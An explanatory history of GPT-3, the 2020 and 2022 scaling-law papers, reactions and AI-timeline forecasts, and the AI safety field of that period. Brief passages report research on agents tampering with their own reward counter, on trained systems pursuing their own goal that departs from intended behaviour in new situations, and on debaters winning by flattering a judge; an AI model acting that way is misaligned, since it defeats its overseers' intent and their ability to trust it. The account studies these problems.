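# GPT-3, Scaling Laws and the New AI Safety Organizations of 2020–2022

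## AI safety before GPT-3

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, described in a paper in May 2020. It had more than a hundred times as many parameters as the company's previous model. AI safety is the field that tries to reduce catastrophic or existential risks from advanced AI. Existential risks are those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Between GPT-3 and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the field gained several of its best-known organizations, including Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, and donors gave it more money. GPT-3 may have been one cause of that growth. At the end of 2019, the field consisted of a few institutes, two company teams and some smaller projects, and much of its work was theory or experiments on toy problems.

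### Language models, parameters and compute

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The parameters start out more or less random. The training program feeds the network real text, checks how much probability the network gave to the word or fragment that came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that word or fragment more likely. It repeats this step an enormous number of times.

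The usual measure of error, the loss, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct piece. With natural logarithms, the loss on a piece is about 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of one in a hundred. The trained model writes by picking a next piece according to its own probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

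Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It rises with the number of parameters and the amount of text, and it accounts for much of the cost of training. Rohin Shah, a Berkeley researcher who ran a newsletter on AI alignment, wrote in his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (2020) that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than elevenfold growth each year.

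OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, the best-known language model of that year. It had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It beat specialized systems on several tests without being trained for any particular task. On a test that asks for the last word of a passage, it got 63% right, compared with a previous record of 59% and human scores above 95%. It produced a reasonable page of prose about half the time on familiar subjects, but it also made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

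Two things in the announcement mattered later. OpenAI's researchers guessed that performance would keep rising with more compute and data, although they had not yet done the work to show it. The company also withheld the full model because it feared the model being used for fake news, impersonation and spam, and it released larger and larger versions over the year.

### What AI safety and alignment mean

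Some researchers use "AI safety" to cover biased algorithms, lost jobs or online disinformation. The people in this history mostly used the term more narrowly, for work to prevent very capable AI from doing harm on the scale of a civilization. Technical AI safety is the scientific and engineering part of that work. Much of the rest is governance, the study of what governments and companies should do about AI.

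Alignment means making an AI system reliably try to do what its designers or users intend. It concerns the system's goals rather than its ability. A chess program that loses because it calculates badly is weak, not misaligned, and better engineering will help. A program is misaligned if it skilfully pursues something its owner never wanted, and the problem gets worse as the program becomes more capable.

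Writers at the time did not all define alignment the same way. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) defined it as ensuring that AI systems reliably do what humans want, then asked which wants should count, since people have biases, lack expertise and have limited time. One answer is to aim for what a person would say with their biases pointed out, access to all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell doubted that the idea is well defined for real humans, which was one reason they wanted experiments with people.

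Shah's basic case for AI safety work was that nothing obliges a system more capable than humans to treat them well, just as nothing obliges humans to treat gorillas well. Anyone building such a system should therefore have a good technical reason to expect that it will treat humans well, and, according to Shah, nobody had one. Shah reported that the field generally agreed on this much. People disagreed widely about the rest. Some thought disaster was the default outcome. Others expected AI to improve gradually, with early failures serving as warnings that would lead ordinary machine learning researchers to fix the problems.

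### The groups and their funders

The oldest of the groups was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. Its researchers worked on the mathematics of idealized agents, for instance how a reasoner should make decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about. MIRI spent about $6 million in 2019, more than any other organization devoted to alignment alone. Since 2018 it had kept most of its new results private by default, so outsiders had little to judge it by.

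Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study all kinds of threats to human survival. Its work on AI ranged from technical papers to strategy. In 2019, Eric Drexler of FHI argued that superintelligence might arrive as a collection of specialized services rather than as a single all-purpose agent. Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016, studied how a machine could infer what people want from their behavior while remaining uncertain about its inferences.

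The other two were part of companies trying to build general AI. DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010 and by then owned by Google, had a safety team that studied, among other things, how an agent might tamper with its own reward. An agent that earns points for cleaning a room could get a high score by altering the points counter, and the team looked for designs that remove the incentive to do so. The safety team at OpenAI, founded in 2015, tried to train systems from human judgments. OpenAI's summary of Irving and Askell's paper describes the method as asking people what they want, training a model on their answers, then optimizing the AI system to do well according to that model.

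Andreas Stuhlmüller founded Ought, one of the smaller organizations, in San Francisco in 2018. It tested whether people could answer hard questions by splitting them into easy ones. By 2019 it had begun using GPT-2 instead of people to answer the easy questions.

Much of AI safety's money and many of its recruits came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Many of the movement's members began with global health charities. Some came to think that preventing human extinction was an even better use of money because so many future lives depend on it. They also thought that hardly anyone was working on the risk from AI.

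The movement's largest funder of AI safety was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Dustin Moskovitz, who made a fortune from Facebook and the software company Asana, finances it with Cari Tuna. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016. CHAI launched that year, and the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" began a more practical style of research by recasting worries about advanced AI as problems that machine learning researchers could study. Open Philanthropy later supported CHAI, MIRI and Ought.

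Spending on AI safety was small compared with spending in the AI industry. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. That same year, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI alone. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because an investment is not a yearly budget.

### Games, missing ideas and the trouble with experiments

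Most of these people did not expect that they would have to make a text predictor safe. Jan Leike moved from a research post at FHI to DeepMind and then to OpenAI, where he became head of alignment in 2021, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization that interviewed him about his later work. Leike has recalled that a few years earlier, the path to general AI seemed to be training reinforcement learning agents from scratch in a wide range of games and virtual worlds. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and adjusts itself to get more reward.

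That is one person's memory from after the fact, but it fits what people were excited about at the time. Shah's review lists the AI results of 2019 that Shah found most interesting, and reinforcement learning takes up the larger share. DeepMind's AlphaStar became extremely good at the strategy game StarCraft. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota, a team battle game. MuZero, also from DeepMind, mastered Go, chess, shogi and a set of Atari games using a model of each game that it had learned itself. GPT-2 and its rivals get a single entry, which describes them as "eerily good at capturing language".

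Another camp thought that current methods lacked something essential, perhaps causal reasoning, and that no amount of compute would supply it without new ideas. Shah replied that for any such property, some neural network could encode it, so the useful questions are how large the network must be and how long training would take to find it. The disagreement affected timelines, or estimates of when AI able to transform the economy or match humans at most work will arrive. Those dates are hard to estimate if progress depends on new insights, but if it depends on compute, forecasters can start to extrapolate from trends.

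Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that several of its future founders, then at OpenAI, worked out scaling laws in 2019, and that those results helped to justify training GPT-3. These founders were unsure how far the trend would go. They later listed logical reasoning, long-term memory and learning speed among the "walls" that might have stopped it.

Both of the more common expectations made it hard to design an informative safety experiment. To test game-playing agents, a researcher could build a gridworld, a simple board of squares on which an agent moves, and put a hazard in it. In 2019, Zachary Kenton and colleagues trained agents in a handful of gridworlds and tested whether they avoided lava in new ones. Some of the agents walked into it. But the lava was the same in training and in the test, and the penalty for touching it was mild, so the failures may have reflected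 the penalty more than any general weakness. A deeper problem is that such agents have no concept of honesty, harm or anyone's wishes, so researchers have to specify the danger by hand and mostly learn about their own specification.

Irving and Askell similarly complained that safety research was often limited to video games, robotics and gridworlds, while the human side of the problem might only show up when people and machines discussed questions of value in ordinary language. Their method was debate, in which two AI systems give rival answers to a question and take turns arguing. A human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning system. The hope is that lies are easier to expose than to defend, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

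In an example Irving and Askell give, two debaters argue over where someone should go on holiday, one proposing Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this argument without already knowing about expedited passports, which is how debate might let people supervise systems that know more than they do. But a judge with strong prejudices might reward whichever debater flattered them, and debate would then amplify the prejudice. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works only if the judge's ability is above some threshold, though they admitted that this was only an intuition.

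Testing debate required debaters who could argue, which the machine learning systems of early 2019 could not do. Researchers had tried debate on small images of handwritten digits, but this tested the rules of the game much more than the judge. Irving and Askell therefore proposed having people play the AI debaters, which could test the judges but could not show what a trained system would do to win.

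Researchers who believed that the crucial ideas were still missing had even less to test, because the systems that worried them did not exist and might look nothing like the ones that did. Pure theory made sense in that position, and MIRI was not alone in doing it. One of the most discussed papers of 2019, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, described how training could produce a system with its own goal, which performs well in training but departs from the intended behavior in new situations. The argument was careful, but it gave experimenters no clear example to study.

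Anthropic later gave the need for large models as a main reason for its existence, writing that methods such as debate can only work on them. A company that builds large models has an interest in that conclusion, but Irving and Askell had described the same limitation of smaller models more than a year before GPT-3 came out.

In 2017 a team at OpenAI under Dario Amodei, who would later lead Anthropic, used human judgments to teach a simulated figure to do backflips. Amodei wanted to move beyond such toy problems, and language seemed the natural next step, but GPT-1, the first model in the series, was too limited. This small group saw a larger language model both as a subject for safety research and as a step toward more powerful AI.

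### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and withholds the full model |
| November 2019 | OpenAI releases the full GPT-2 |
| January 2020 | OpenAI researchers publish scaling laws for language models: a model's prediction error falls predictably as parameters, data or compute grow |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper |
| June 2020 | OpenAI begins to let selected outside users try GPT-3 |
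| July 2020 | Volunteers start EleutherAI to build open models of the same kind |
| December 2020 | OpenAI announces that Dario Amodei is leaving; several colleagues leave around the same time |
| 2021 | Amodei and other former OpenAI staff found Anthropic; Paul Christiano, also formerly of OpenAI, founds the Alignment Research Center; Redwood Research begins its alignment work |
| Early 2022 | The FTX Future Fund, a charity built on cryptocurrency wealth, opens in February; members of EleutherAI found the company Conjecture |
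| 11 November 2022 | The cryptocurrency exchange FTX files for bankruptcy, and its Future Fund shuts down |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

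## What the scaling laws and GPT-3 showed

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, its researchers were guessing that more compute and data would keep improving such models. Within a year they had measured the effect. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) reported that a model's loss falls along simple, predictable curves as parameters, data or compute increase. GPT-3 followed four months later, extending the compute curve a hundredfold and letting OpenAI test what such a large model could do.

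### How the team measured scaling

Kaplan and colleagues worked mainly with Transformers, the type of neural network behind all the GPT models. Their smallest had 768 parameters and their largest 1.5 billion, about the size of GPT-2. Their text came from about 20 million web pages linked on Reddit. They included only pages whose links had a few upvotes, a rough sign that someone had found them worth reading. The pages contained about 23 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes and predicts.

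They then changed one thing at a time. To study size, they trained models of many sizes on all the text until the loss had nearly stopped falling. To study data, they trained one design on smaller and smaller portions of the text, down to about 22 million tokens. They also varied the network's depth and width while holding the number of parameters fixed, and found that shape hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's design, which has 48 narrower layers.

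Performance depended strongly on model size, data and compute, and followed a power law in each. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. The relationship plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, which makes it easy to extrapolate.

| What limits the model | Fitted loss | Effect of ten times more |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, *N* | (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076 | 16% lower loss |
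| Data, *D*, in tokens | (5.4 × 10¹³ / *D*)^0.095 | 20% lower loss |
| Compute, *C*, in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / *C*)^0.050 | 11% lower loss |

A petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹. Each formula applies only when the other two quantities are not limiting the model's performance. The large constants depend on how the software splits text into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents are the main finding, and they held over eight orders of magnitude in compute and six in parameters, but only a little over two in data.

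The paper also advised that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger, roughly double the data, and stop training while the loss is still about 10% above where it would eventually settle. "Big models may be more important than big data", the team wrote. This advice shaped GPT-3 and most of its early rivals, but later turned out to be the weakest part of the paper.

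Kaplan and colleagues had no theory of why the laws held, and called the ones for model size and compute "especially mysterious". They knew the trends had to end eventually, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can get its loss to zero. Their formulas also contradict each other at large enough scales. Their recipe adds data so slowly as compute grows that the compute formula eventually predicts a loss below the minimum the data formula gives for that much text. They estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters and 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, and expected the laws to fail at or before that point.

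### From GPT-2 to GPT-3 by formula

The exponent for parameters is small, 0.076, so increasing parameters tenfold lowers the loss by 16%, as the table shows (10^−0.076 ≈ 0.84). GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times GPT-2's 1.5 billion, so the formula predicts a loss about 30% lower (117^−0.076 ≈ 0.70).

The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for GPT-2's size and 1.60 for GPT-3's. A loss of 2.30 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 10% on average (using the geometric mean). At 1.60, the probability is about 20%. So a model more than a hundred times larger would give about twice the probability to the correct next fragment of a web page.

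This estimate is a little optimistic because the formula assumes training until the loss stops falling, and OpenAI stopped training GPT-3 well before that. The compute formula, which allows for early stopping, predicts a loss close to 1.8 for the amount of compute used to train GPT-3. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on a different mix of text. The calculation therefore gives the approximate size of the effect but isn't accurate to two decimal places.

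These figures don't show what a model with a loss of 1.8 can do that a model with a loss of 2.3 cannot. Kaplan and colleagues listed this as an open question. They suspected that smooth curves might hide abrupt changes in ability, and compared the curves to economic growth, which can look steady in the aggregate without showing which inventions are driving it.

### The model and its training

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. The name GPT-3 usually refers to the largest. The design was nearly the same as GPT-2's, so the main difference was size. According to the paper's list of contributions, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish made the initial prediction that a giant language model would show continued gains.

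Most of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team cut 45 terabytes of it to 570 gigabytes by favoring pages that resembled better-edited text and dropping near-duplicates. They added an expanded collection of pages linked from Reddit, two collections of books, and English Wikipedia. Training drew more heavily on the sources the team thought were better, going through Wikipedia more than three times but covering less than half of the filtered crawl.

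Each of the eight models trained on 300 billion tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition to produce the prediction, and working out the adjustments to the parameters takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. For the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, that comes to about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, close to the paper's figure of 3.14 × 10²³. This is about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, compared with tens for a model of GPT-2's size, and is within a factor of three of the point by which Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to have failed.

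As the scaling laws predicted, the loss on held-out text stayed close to a power law for two more orders of magnitude of compute, though Brown and colleagues saw what might be a slight bend at the end.

### What GPT-3 could do from a few examples

Researchers usually adapted a language model to a particular task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples of the task. Brown and colleagues instead used few-shot learning, in which the user puts a handful of worked examples in the prompt and the model continues the text, with no change to its parameters. To get a translation, a user might supply several English sentences, each followed by its French version, and then one more English sentence. The most likely continuation is the French version of that last sentence. The prompt could hold 2,048 tokens, which usually left room for 10 to 100 examples.

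GPT-3 had to answer general knowledge questions from a test called TriviaQA without looking anything up. It got 64.3% right with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with a few dozen. The best fine-tuned model that also answered from memory had scored 60.5%, and a fine-tuned system able to search 21 million documents had scored 68.0%. GPT-3 did less well on Natural Questions, whose questions tend to depend on fine details from Wikipedia, scoring 29.9% against a fine-tuned model's 36.6%. On a third set, WebQuestions, the examples raised its score from 14.4% to 41.5%.

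GPT-2 had scored 63% on a test of guessing a passage's last word, and by 2020 the record was 68%. GPT-3 reached 86.4%, partly because the format included examples, which indicated that the answer must be exactly one word.

The arithmetic results are more surprising because nobody had set out to teach the model arithmetic. The team wrote problems in plain English, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and counted only exact answers. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, along with 80.2% of three-digit additions and 94.2% of three-digit subtractions. Accuracy fell to about 25% with four digits and to 9 or 10% with five. Accuracy on two-digit multiplication was 29.2%.

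GPT-3 is unlikely to have mostly memorized its sums from the web text it was trained on. The team searched the training text for 2,000 of its three-digit addition problems, written in two common ways, and found 17. For subtraction it found 2 out of 2,000. The search would have missed sums laid out in other ways, such as in tables. But many of the model's wrong answers also looked like failures to carry a one, the kind of mistake that comes from doing a calculation badly.

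In the test most relevant to misuse, the team took 25 headlines from a news website and had models of different sizes write short articles for them. About 80 Americans per model read a mixture of real and generated articles and judged whether a person or a model had written each one. They were right 86% of the time for a deliberately bad model, 76% for the smallest regular model and 52% for GPT-3, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The figure was also 52% for longer articles of about 500 words. The readers were members of the public recruited online and were not allowed to look anything up. GPT-3 had no access to the events behind the headlines and invented the details, so an editor who could check the facts would have done much better.

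### Where it failed

GPT-3 was poor at comparing two pieces of text. On a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than chance, and rewording the prompt did not help. On a difficult test of whether one statement follows from another, the smaller models scored about 33%, which is chance for three options, and GPT-3 scored about 40% on the hardest round. On a reading comprehension test made up of high school English exams, it scored 46.8%, while the best fine-tuned system scored 90%.

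Some of GPT-3's failures look odd beside its successes. It could use a made-up word plausibly in a sentence when given the definition, and it could strip stray punctuation out of a word two times in three, but it could almost never restore a reversed word. The team noticed that it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. Its longer texts were repetitive, drifted off topic and sometimes contradicted themselves. It also reproduced prejudices in its training text, such as associating Islam with terrorism more than it did other religions.

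Some of the good results may also be inflated, because the training text contained test questions. The team had tried to remove them, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. They instead scored the model again on only the questions with no detectable overlap with the training text, and most scores barely changed. They marked two tests as suspect and dropped several others.

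It was also unclear whether GPT-3 learned new skills from the examples in the prompt or only used them to identify which existing skill to apply. Its ability to translate must have come from training, since a few sentence pairs are not enough to learn a language. The punctuation puzzles suggest that it did learn from the prompt, because such puzzles are unlikely to be common on the web, and GPT-3 solved 8% of them with an instruction alone but 67% with examples. Brown and colleagues thought the answer probably differed from task to task.

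### Measured losses and inferred abilities

OpenAI had measured a smooth fall in loss over many orders of magnitude. People who changed their plans because of GPT-3 were mostly acting on an inference from this result, that useful abilities would keep appearing as the loss fell.

GPT-3's results were decent evidence that larger models make better use of examples in the prompt. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, accuracy rose with model size, and it rose faster when the prompt contained examples. But the gains varied widely between tasks. OpenAI's second-largest model had 13 billion parameters, and by the Kaplan formula, going from there to 175 billion lowers the loss by about 18%. Nobody could have predicted from the loss curve that the same step would raise accuracy on three-digit addition from under 10% to 80% but leave accuracy on spelling words backwards near zero.

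Some of the suddenness probably comes from the scoring. A sum counts as right only if every digit is right, so steady improvement on each digit can produce a sudden jump in the score. If a model gets each of three digits right 45% of the time, independently, it gets the whole answer right 9% of the time. At 93% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 80% of the time.

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues demonstrated this on a small scale in a second OpenAI paper, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (October 2020). They asked GPT-3 models of different sizes "What is 6 times 4?" and recorded the probability each model assigned to each possible answer. The smallest models favored small numbers close to those in the question, somewhat larger ones began to favor multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest confidently favored 24. Mid-sized models answered George Washington when asked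 for the second president of the United States, as well as when asked for the first. The loss on the correct answer improved smoothly with size for both the multiplication and second-president questions, although a user would have seen wrong answers up to some size and right ones beyond it.

The main purpose of that paper was to find out whether scaling laws were peculiar to language. Henighan and colleagues trained Transformers on about 100 million web images shrunk to tiny sizes, on 100 hours of video, on images paired with captions, and on computer-generated mathematics problems. The same kind of curve fitted all of them, with one addition:

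*L*(*x*) = *L*∞ + (*x*₀ / *x*)^α

Here *x* is the model's size or the compute, and *L*∞ is a floor below which the loss cannot fall, however much either increases. The floor is an estimate of how unpredictable the data itself is. The rest of the loss is the part a better model could still remove. Ten times the compute removed about 21% of that part for images of 32 by 32 pixels, 28% for video and 32% for mathematics. For language the team could not find the floor, even with GPT-3's results included, so they could not estimate how much improvement was still possible.

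Two of their findings bear on the inference in opposite ways. The team retrained its image models to sort pictures into categories. Accuracy kept improving with model size even after the original image-predicting loss had almost reached its floor, so a flattening loss curve did not mean that useful learning had stopped. In mathematics, larger models did better on problems harder than those in training, but only to the extent that they also did better on the ordinary ones. Two models of different sizes with the same training loss performed about equally on the harder problems.

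Henighan and colleagues still suggested that many abilities might lie on a spectrum, with models gradually gaining them as they grew. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) records that several participants in discussions of GPT-3 likewise expected even larger models to pick up more advanced skills from a few examples. Dario Amodei, Kaplan and McCandlish, who co-wrote all three OpenAI papers and later helped found Anthropic, had seen the scaling prediction come true on every kind of data they tried. This was strong evidence about the loss but only suggestive about abilities, and it gave little indication of which abilities would come next.

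### Chinchilla and the division of compute

For nearly two years after GPT-3, developers mostly followed the advice to put extra compute into model size. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) then showed that this advice was wrong. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split between size and data in three ways. In one of them, they fixed the total compute, trained models of many sizes with it, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. Loss was higher for smaller models, which lacked capacity, and for larger ones, which used up the compute before they had trained on enough text. The team repeated this for nine compute budgets to find how the best size changed with compute.

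All three methods led to the conclusion that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 3.2 times as large and train it on about 3.2 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues read the older advice as calling for a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text.

They traced much of the difference to the timetable for adjusting a model's parameters during training. The adjustments start large and shrink on a timetable set in advance, and a model does best if the timetable ends when training does. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same timetable for every model, regardless of how much text they were studying. Losses measured partway through a run were therefore higher than they would have been if the run had been planned to end there, which skewed the comparison toward larger models. Many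 of their models were also very small, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

To test the new rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but gave it a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
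| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla beat the other three models on a large range of tests. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute used to train GPT-3 would have been enough to train a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. That model would probably have been better and much cheaper to run.

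The correction left the main claim of 2020 intact and in one way strengthened it. OpenAI had spent its compute inefficiently and still got GPT-3, so better models were possible for the same money. But the correction changed what limited progress, because the amount of training text now mattered as much as model size. Parameter counts, which had dominated the headlines, became a poor guide to a model's quality.

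The Chinchilla rule is an approximation too. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the original data and disputed the precision of some published estimates. The rule also minimizes only the compute used for training. A smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run, so a developer who expects heavy use has a reason to go past 20 tokens per parameter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes scaling laws as local fits to experiments, whose slopes can vary with conditions, and warns against treating them as a universal theorem.

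The inference about abilities has held up well. Models kept gaining useful new skills through 2025 and 2026, far beyond those in GPT-3's test suite. It is harder to say how much of this is due to scale alone. Brown and colleagues had expected that scaling up pure text prediction would hit limits. To get past them, they suggested learning from human judgments, reinforcement learning and training on images, all of which developers later used.

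## How people outside OpenAI reacted in 2020

OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper at the end of May 2020 without a blog post or a press campaign. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who had earlier trained GPT-2 to write poetry, wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the paper seemed to have gone almost unnoticed. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern (2022) recalled that most comments had been scornful and that people thought it absurd to train a model more than a hundred times larger for moderate gains on benchmarks.

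### Publicity without mass use

The model got far more attention than the paper. OpenAI began letting selected developers use it in June, and by mid-July they were posting demonstrations on Twitter. In one of the best known, Sharif Shameem typed a description of a web page layout and GPT-3 wrote the code for it. By the end of July, Frank Chen and Sonal Chokshi of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had explained the "buzz" in a double-length podcast episode, *16 Minutes on the News #37* (2020). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted that the hype was "way too much". In September the *Guardian* ran an opinion piece its editors had assembled from eight GPT-3 drafts, and asked readers in the headline if they were scared yet.

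Hardly any of those readers could try GPT-3. OpenAI counted tens of thousands of developers in March 2021 and kept a waiting list until that November, whereas ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. Governments did little in response. The European Commission published the first draft of its AI law in April 2021 with no rules aimed at general-purpose models, and legislators added them later. When the editors of Asterisk, a magazine with roots in effective altruism, began commissioning an issue on AI in January 2023, they expected their biggest task to be persuading anyone outside a small circle of worriers to take the risks seriously. The public conversation changed within a couple of months.

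The safety organizations of 2021 and 2022 started before language models were widely used or had drawn much political attention. But people who followed technology news had already heard of GPT-3 in the summer of 2020.

### The case for a turning point

In an essay, Gwern defended the "scaling hypothesis", which holds that once researchers have an architecture that can be scaled up, they can produce intelligence just by training ever larger networks on ever more varied data, without designing reasoning or memory by hand.

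Part of Gwern's argument was that a model cannot predict some text correctly without learning about physics, logic or what a character in a story believes. Gwern measured error in bits per character, which uses base-2 logarithms and counts characters rather than tokens. A model that has learned nothing has an error of 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is reduces this to about 5, and learning words and their associations reduces it to 2 or 3. Humans reach about 0.7. Near the human level, the remaining errors are rare and subtle. In one of Gwern's examples, a 73-character sentence about Janelle and some ice cream, the model has to predict either "he" or "she". A blind guess adds one bit of error, so predicting the right word with certainty lowers the sentence's average by only 1/73 of a bit, or about 0.014 bits per character. A great many such cases make up the last few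 tenths of a bit, including some that depend on physics, logic or a character's beliefs.

Before GPT-3, Gwern had never been convinced by the argument that a network trained to predict text would come to understand the world. A perfect predictor would need that understanding, but a real network might need more text than exists, or might learn only surface patterns. GPT-3 was evidence against these doubts. Gwern had expected the gains from scale to be tailing off by about 100 billion parameters, but they were not. The model had also developed few-shot learning without being designed for it, even though it used a 2018 architecture with known flaws and cost very little by the standards of big science.

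In the essay, Gwern projected that about a thousand times more compute would cut the loss by roughly another 30%, but wrote "I don't know" about what abilities that would bring.

Gwern also doubted that other companies would follow quickly. In Gwern's view, DeepMind expected to build intelligence module by module, and Google's other AI researchers wanted things they could put into products. Gwern thought both groups had the money and chips to follow but lacked the conviction to do it.

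Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, feared that people could already build transformative AI and would very soon realize it. Jones (2020), in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, called the period before they realize it an overhang. Jones put the cost of GPT-3 at about $5 million for compute and perhaps $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent something like $100 billion a year on research and equipment, so they could easily afford $1 billion for a model 100 times larger.

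Jones also considered other obstacles. The scaling laws were expected to fail not far beyond GPT-3. Nobody had linked hundreds of thousands of chips to train one model, and several such projects at once might exhaust Nvidia's supply. Jones still thought money was probably the main limit, and expected GPT-3 to prompt projects 100 times larger within months.

This did not happen, and even Megatron-Turing NLG, announced in late 2021, was only about three times GPT-3's size. Nine months after the post, Jones called it "shrill" and admitted to having mistaken an extreme reaction for a typical one. Jones had dropped everything after GPT-3 to move into AI safety, and knew of nobody else who had, even in circles where one would expect it. This evidence covers only one person's acquaintances, but it counts against the simplest account, that researchers saw GPT-3 and promptly changed careers.

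Lukas Finnveden tried to calculate how far scaling would go. Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, took the published scores of all eight GPT-3 models on 11 kinds of task and rescaled them:

rescaled score = (score − chance) / (best possible score − chance)

On this scale, guessing counts as 0 and a perfect performance as 1. All eight models had trained on the same amount of text, which was more than was efficient for the small ones, so plotting scores against model size would have understated the value of scale. Finnveden therefore plotted the scores against each model's loss and used the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues to calculate how much compute a lower loss would take. Because scores can't exceed 100%, Finnveden extended the trends with S-curves as well as straight lines.

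At the prices Finnveden assumed, $1 billion would buy 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, about 760 times GPT-3's training compute. Near-perfect scores would need at least roughly that much. Finnveden thought they were more likely than not with 100,000 to a million times GPT-3's training compute, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better algorithms and cheaper chips might reduce the cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion within ten years. A model with near-perfect scores could take over a lot of customer service and routine office work, but probably not most of the economy.

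Finnveden became less worried about sudden jumps because GPT-3's scores were in line with those of the smaller models. Later research has supported the general approach. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), the research group Epoch found that overall scores followed a fairly smooth S-curve as compute increased across five orders of magnitude.

### Timelines and biological anchors

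Some people who brought their timelines forward in 2020 had begun to do so before GPT-3. Alex Irpan, a machine learning researcher interested in robotics, had guessed in 2015 that there was a 50% chance that AI would be able to match humans at almost all economically valuable work by 2050. In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (2020), Irpan moved that date to 2045 and the 10% date from 2045 to 2035. Irpan gave several reasons, including better research tools and faster progress in learning from unlabelled data, and now credited compute with about 65% of progress rather than half. Irpan had changed the dates before developers started playing with GPT-3, though their demonstrations prompted the post.

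The most influential forecast of the year was a long draft report on when to expect transformative AI, which Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy circulated in September 2020. In a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra defined transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

Cotra's central method starts with an estimate of how many operations per second the human brain performs, multiplies it by ten in case artificial networks are less efficient, and converts the result into a number of parameters. She then uses scaling laws to estimate how many training examples a network of that size would need. The compute needed for each example depends on the "horizon length", which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. For GPT-3 that is a single token,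 which a person reads in about a quarter of a second. For a task such as mastering a new skill, it could be hours or days, and training would take correspondingly more compute.

The last step is to forecast when a developer could afford that much compute, given trends in chip prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency. Cotra also included other anchors, such as the computation that all animal brains performed over the course of evolution, and took a weighted average. According to Finnveden, the 80% interval for the number of parameters ran from 3 × 10¹¹, about twice GPT-3's size, to 10¹⁸.

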